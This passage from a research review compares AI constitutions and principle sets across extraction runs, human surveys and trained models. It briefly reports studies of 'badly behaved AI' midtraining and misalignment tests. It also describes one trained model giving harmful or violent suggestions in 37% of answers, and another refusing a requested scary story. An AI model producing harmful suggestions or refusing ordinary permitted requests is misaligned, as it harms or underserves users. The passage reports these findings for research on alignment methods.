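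Most methods helped, but even the best left a lot of disagreement, and no method was best for every rule. Treating whatever a rule doesn't mention as deliberately left out worked best for the rules about equality and human control but had no effect on the rule about caution. The best figures slightly understate the disagreement because they are the lowest of 12 attempts. A researcher who tries several methods should use some cases to choose one and other cases to measure agreement.

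Broad readings could increase agreement between two principle sets by hiding a real disagreement. A model that reads P for its purpose may decide that P is meant to prevent hurtful lies, and so permit the lie about the surprise party, which the text of P forbids. P and Q would then give the same verdict on a case where their texts differ. All five models leaned towards broad readings when they had no instructions, so a comparison that doesn't specify how to read the principles carries the same risk. A narrow reading stays closer to the text each run produced.

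### Rewriting rules until readers agree

The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. He and colleagues replaced the panel with one model, Qwen2.5-32B, which judged each scenario 12 times, once with each method of interpretation, and they calculated the entropy of its 12 answers. A smaller model proposed new wordings. They either prompted it with scenarios on which the answers had split or trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for consistent answers and a smaller one for staying close to the original text. The table shows the best revisions that people accepted as faithful to the original.

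| Original rule: the answer must … | Revised rule: the answer must … | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| respect privacy, reputation, property and similar rights | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |
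| respect freedom of thought, expression, religion and so on | contain nothing that violates these freedoms | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |

These reductions are much larger than those from fixing a method. They show that the method of interpretation no longer makes much difference for one model, but different models might still disagree.

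Part of the gain may also come from rules becoming too easy to judge. A recipe neither discourages nor promotes torture, so it's debatable whether it complies with the original rule, but it clearly complies with the new one. If nearly every everyday answer complies with the new rule, agreement will be high for the same reason that P and Q agreed on 90 of 100 everyday lies. An answer to someone who defends torture would be a better test.

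The revised torture rule is also weaker than the original, because an answer that stays silent about torture satisfies the new rule but not the old one. He and colleagues asked seven people whether each revision had substantially changed the meaning. Most said this one hadn't, though the average score was only 0.43 on a scale from −1 (changed) to 1 (preserved). As with the paraphrases in the section on entailment, people can accept a new wording as equivalent even though it requires less.

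Of the five rules rewritten without the reward for staying close to the text, only one was judged by most annotators to have kept its meaning. One revision replaced the rule about long-term risks with a demand for an "original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", and its average score was −0.86. A researcher who clarifies two principle sets before comparing them should therefore check each new version against its original. Otherwise, the comparison may be between two sets that neither run produced.

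### Repeated runs that report only accuracy

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, extracted principles from another collection of chatbot preferences, HelpSteer3. A rubric is their term for a principle set with detailed checks under each heading. They ran the procedure five times on different samples of pairs and got a different rubric each time. On four benchmarks and with two models as judges, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was at most 0.38 percentage points.

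Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that the procedure is stable. Its accuracy is stable, but they don't report how often the five rubrics led to the same verdicts. On RewardBench2, one of the benchmarks, the rubrics averaged 82.15 per cent accuracy with the larger judge, so two of them could agree on as few as 64 per cent of the questions. The true figure is probably much higher, partly because the same judge applied all five and got 75.62 per cent right without a rubric. The runs also used different samples, so a real difference between rubrics could come from the data rather than from chance in the extraction.

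*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether differences in wording matter when the meaning is the same. It used six methods, including Inverse Constitutional AI, to obtain principle sets for each of four collections of chatbot preferences, and measured three kinds of consistency. With the most consistent method, the preferred answer changed in 13.9 per cent of cases when the same judge repeated its work. Agreement between three different judges reached at most 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

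In the third test, the most useful one here, Roy and colleagues paraphrased the principles and compared the scores answers received under each wording. For the best method, the rank correlation was 0.70, where 1 means identical rankings. A principle and its paraphrase are like P and P*, so even sets with the same content can rank answers quite differently when a model applies them. Agreement between two extraction runs should therefore be judged against a paraphrase baseline as well as plain repetition. However, the correlation is between scores from 0 to 10, and a small change in score often leaves the verdict unchanged.

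### A study that measured agreement between sets

The clearest comparison of repeated runs comes from software engineering. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had a model write a list of about ten weighted criteria for judging proposed changes to a program. This isn't extraction, because the model worked from the task description and existing code without seeing any verdicts. But they generated three lists independently for each of 100 tasks and had the same model apply all of them, as a comparison of extraction runs requires.

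Overall, the three sets of lists were almost equally good at distinguishing working changes from failing ones. The chance that a working change scored higher than a failing one on the same task was 0.842, 0.842 and 0.818. The sets also had nearly the same average number of criteria and gave nearly the same weight to each of four broad categories. Someone who compared only these summaries would have concluded that the runs agreed.

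Gerek and colleagues then compared the rankings of four changes per task, averaging five rounds of judging under each list to reduce noise. The rankings under any two lists matched on only 33 to 37 of the 100 tasks. With the list fixed, all five rounds gave the same ranking on 63 tasks, even though this is a stricter test. Each change's scores also varied about four times as much between lists (a standard deviation of 0.081) as between rounds with one list (0.020).

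Noise in the judging can't explain a difference of that size, so the lists did lead to different rankings despite their equal accuracy. Requiring the same order for all four items is a strict test, because two lists can agree on most pairs and still fail it. Software tasks may also differ from moral cases. Still, this is direct evidence that sets one model wrote from the same material can differ even when they are equally accurate. The matched pair from PRISM couldn't provide that evidence.

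*Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) also compares repeated runs of a model, which looks for themes in qualitative research data. It reports kappa and cosine similarity, both of which compare the lists of themes rather than what the lists imply about cases. Its kappa measures whether the same themes turn up in both runs, not whether they apply to the same passages.

### Repeat agreement on moral verdicts

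No published study seems to repeat extraction from moral verdicts and compare the resulting principle sets. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) does provide a baseline for the verdicts themselves. It collected 129,156 judgments from four models on everyday conflicts, taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models judged without a list of principles. When they judged the same story again, their verdicts changed in 4 to 13 per cent of cases.

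If two principle sets agreed on 80 per cent of such stories, and self-disagreement is the rate at which two runs differ, the noise-corrected estimate of their real difference would be about 17 per cent at the low end of the self-disagreement range and about 9 per cent at the high end. That range could change once the models apply a principle set.

Telling the same events from another point of view altered 24.3 per cent of the models' verdicts, compared with 7.5 per cent for superficial edits to the text, which is within the range of the models' own inconsistency. A researcher who tested one set of principles on first-person accounts and the other on third-person summaries of the same conflicts could therefore find a large disagreement even if the two sets were identical.

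## Whole principle sets compared by people and by the models trained on them

A researcher can show people two principle sets in full, or train a model on each and compare the models, instead of applying the sets to cases. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) did both in *Beyond Preferences*, with two sets of ten principles for chatbots.

One set came from Inverse Constitutional AI, a procedure that Findeis and colleagues introduced. A model wrote the principles from preferences between chatbot answers in the HelpSteer2 collection, and it had to infer the reasons for each choice. Such inferences can easily be wrong. In one example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two answers politely ask what this means. The annotator chose the longer answer and wrote that the other seemed snarky and dismissive, but a model might infer that the annotator chose it for its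 detail.

Bell and colleagues call their own method Grounded Constitutional AI. Five of its ten principles also came from HelpSteer2, but the model worked from the annotators' written reasons. The other five came from the PRISM survey, in which people described in their own words how AI should behave. No verdicts went into those five, so the two sets differ in data as well as method.

### What people said about the two sets

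Fifty-one people read both sets, in random order, and said which they preferred. They also judged which set had the better moral grounding, which was more coherent (free of contradictions between its own principles) and which a diverse community could more easily accept.

| Question | Grounded set | Inverse set | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Preference for governing AI in the US | 40 | 10 | 1 |
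| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Acceptable to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 |

Another 50 people rated six principles each, three from each set, one at a time. The preference for the grounded set disappeared. Average personal agreement was 4.57 out of 5 for the inverse principles and 4.44 for the grounded ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The inverse principles also scored higher on fairness (4.33 against 4.08).

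Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. There is also a simpler explanation. Hardly anyone objects to "Directly answers the user's specific request", so the ratings were close to the top of the scale. But a list of such principles leaves out honesty and harm, which people notice more easily when they see it next to a list that covers them. The written comments fit this explanation. All 70 answers that mentioned valuing safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded set, and one participant described the inverse set as more focused on style.

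### Preferring a set and understanding it as different

The survey measured which set people preferred, which doesn't show whether the two sets mean the same thing. If half of a group preferred P and half preferred Q, P and Q would tie even though they contradict each other. Nearly everyone might prefer P-plus to P because P-plus also covers promises, although the two never conflict. People might even prefer P to P* because P is easier to read.

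The real lists show the same problem. The grounded set prescribes natural expression "over rigid structural constraints", while the inverse set prescribes clear structure with paragraphs. These principles could favour different answers to the same question. Other principles nearly match, such as clear, detailed instructions in one list and a detailed, well-explained answer in the other. The inverse set has no principles on honesty or harm. A win of 41 to 10 doesn't show which principles conflict, which nearly match and which are missing from one set. Neither does the coherence question, which covers only contradictions within each set.

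Researchers could ask people whether an assistant could follow both lists, and ask those who say no for an example. People's answers would have the same weaknesses as their judgments of entailment, but would at least address the right question.

### Two models trained on the two sets

Bell and colleagues then trained a copy of Mistral-7B, a small open language model, on each set. A related model answered 2,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, criticised each answer against a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. They trained each copy on the rewritten answers. The copy then wrote two answers to each of 4,000 prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini picked the one that better fitted a random principle. A last round of training made the copy more likely to give the picked answers.

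The two models did about equally well on standard tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the grounded model got 62.4 per cent right and the inverse model 62.1. On BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, the grounded model got 42.3 per cent right and the inverse model 42.7, and their bias scores were almost identical.

Reading the models' answers gave a different result. The researchers had both models answer 100 prompts from the collection used in training, then labelled the themes in each answer. The table gives the share of answers that contained each of several themes.

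| Theme | Grounded model | Inverse model |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing harm or redirecting the user | 75% | 37% |
| Harmless resources and advice | 66% | 39% |
| Raising ethical considerations | 42% | 16% |
| Opposing discrimination | 29% | 19% |
| Harmful or violent suggestions | 11% | 37% |
| False or misleading information | 0% | 7% |

Of the 12 themes in the full list, all the desirable ones were more common in the grounded model's answers and all the harmful ones were less common. With 100 answers per model, the gap on discrimination could be due to chance, but the largest gaps are far too big for that. The largest gaps appeared because the prompts were about harm, which only the grounded set addresses. This is mostly a difference in coverage, like the difference between P-plus and P, and probably like much of the difference between the matched pair of lists from PRISM.

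### A public constitution and a company's own

An earlier project also compared two sets both as texts and through trained models. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they turned the results into a constitution. The voters fell into two opinion groups, and each statement s received a score for agreement across both:

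GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

A statement that 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other accept scores 0.72, just below the cutoff of about 0.723. Huang and colleagues chose that cutoff so that the public set would contain 95 separate ideas, as many as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. After merging similar statements, they had 75 public principles to compare with Anthropic's 58.

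To judge the overlap, researchers independently tagged the principles by hand with one- or two-word summaries, such as "objectivity", looked for matches, and settled borderline cases by discussion. They found that the sets shared roughly 50 per cent of their concepts. The public set put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what to do rather than what to avoid.

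The 50 per cent figure is hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues don't say what it is a percentage of. If half of the 95 ideas in each set had a match in the other, the sets would share only a third of the distinct ideas in the two combined.

Tags also record a principle's topic but not what it requires. The public set's principle on torture is to choose the answer that "least endorses" it, and the company's is to choose the one that "most discourages and opposes" it. Both would be tagged "torture", but the public version requires less, like the revised torture rule in He and colleagues' study. Tagging can also miss conflicts between principles on different topics. One public principle is to choose answers that go along with the conversation "without filter", while a company principle is to choose whatever would be least objectionable if shared with children.

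Researchers still compare constitutions this way. *Living constitutions* (2026) used structured close reading to compare Anthropic's 2023 constitution with its 2026 successor.

### How the public and company models differed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each set and kept everything else the same, including the data, number of training steps and random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in training).

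| Test | Public model | Company model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The two ratings are Elo scores, calculated from people's choices between the models' answers. A model with a 22-point lead wins about 53 per cent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just significant, but Anthropic's earlier announcement, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), reported no significant difference in either rating.

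On BBQ, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, especially disability and physical appearance. The disability result fits the public set's emphasis on accessibility. In a test of political opinions, neither model favoured one political side more than the other model did, but the public model's answers were 2 to 3 points less similar to those of every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion.

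Two of the researchers also read both constitutions and wrote prompts meant to bring out differences. When asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the company model wrote one. Only the public set contains a principle favouring the "least scary" answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model said no and explained the evidence, while the company model said it had no view. When asked whether murder should be legal, the public model argued against it and the company model declined to discuss it, but neither supported the idea, so they differed more in manner than in verdict. These examples show where the models differ but not how often, because the prompts were written to find differences.

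Asking a model about its principles is less reliable. Huang and colleagues asked the public model whether it agreed with a principle against giving information without high confidence in it. The model first answered that it agreed, but then added that withholding information because of low confidence could limit transparency, which is close to an objection.

The company's staff wrote one of these sets and members of the public supplied the other, so there was no reason to expect them to match. The grounded and inverse sets also came partly from different people. Both studies therefore show how the measures behave when principles differ, but not how much the principles vary between two extraction runs on the same verdicts.

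### Why different principles can produce similar models

Training weakens the influence of each principle. In Bell and colleagues' procedure, a principle had a one in ten chance of being used each time, so it shaped only about 200 of the 2,000 rewritten answers and 400 of the 4,000 comparisons. The rewriting instructions also required the model to refuse unsafe requests, whichever principle it was using. This may be why the inverse model reduced or redirected harm in 37 per cent of its answers, though none of its principles was about harm. It may also be why the models' bias scores barely differed, though only the grounded set includes impartiality.

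A principle has even less effect if none of the training prompts are about its topic. Anthropic used the same prompts to train both models and later called this "likely a mistake", because some public principles may have been unrelated to those prompts.

Other training can also override what a model learned from a principle set. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about choosing crews for trading ships, which described either following a charter of rules or maximising profit. They then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, much as P and Q agree on the four recorded lies. When the motives later conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the profit model chose profit 92 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured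 the opposite motive cut these figures to 13 and 46 per cent.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found something similar with documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. The effects of the badly behaved documents tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason, and models trained on opposite kinds of document got similar scores on realistic tests.

The results also depend on the starting model, since a set that matches the model's existing preferences may seem to have no effect. *MoralReason* (2025), one of the few studies here that used moral dilemmas, rewarded models for reasoning in line with one ethical theory and tested them on new dilemmas. Training raised the score for utilitarian reasoning from 0.21 to 0.96 and for duty-based reasoning from 0.21 to 0.66. Training in virtue ethics brought no improvement, probably because the model already favored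 that theory, with a score of 0.59.

Even when a difference survives training, most benchmarks don't measure it. No principle in either of Bell and colleagues' sets calls for wrong answers about history or physics, so there was little reason for MMLU scores to differ. Chat-based tests can miss differences too. In the ship experiment, two charter models endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, although one followed it 90 per cent of the time and the other 13 per cent.

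Tests in new areas can reveal differences between models trained on the same verdicts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one model on a document that explained preferences between cheeses by affordability, and another on a document that explained the same preferences by loyalty to America. They then fine-tuned both on identical examples about cheese. The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. But different reasons don't always change behaviour. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) gave models the same five rules with different justifications and found little difference on tests of misalignment, honesty and ability, although the models explained their choices with the reasons they had been taught.

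### Why matching principles can produce different models

Training involves chance, so two models trained on the same set can also differ. The random seed affects the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new parameters. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained an older language model, RoBERTa-large, with five different seeds on standard language tasks. On the classification tasks, two versions gave the same answer in 68 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

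A model's safety can also depend on its training seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared groups of five models trained on the same data with the same settings but different seeds. Harmfulness scores varied within these groups, sometimes substantially when the models also sampled their answers at random.

Bell and colleagues and Huang and colleagues each compared only one model per set. Huang and colleagues gave both models the same seeds, which removes one difference between them but doesn't show how much either would have changed with another seed. The lower bias in all nine categories is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all nine scores come from the same two models. If chance made one model less inclined to stereotype in general, that could lower its bias scores in all nine categories.

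To compare two sets of principles, P and Q, through training, a researcher should train several models on each set with different seeds, and several more on P*, a careful paraphrase of P. All of them should then judge the same probe cases, including some on which P and Q appear to conflict. Suppose models trained on P agree with each other on 85 per cent of the cases and with models trained on P* on 84 per cent. If they agree with models trained on Q on only 70 per cent, the extra disagreement probably comes from differences in what P and Q require. If they agree with those models on 84 per cent too, the experiment hasn't detected a difference between P and Q, even though the surprise party and murderer examples show that there is one.
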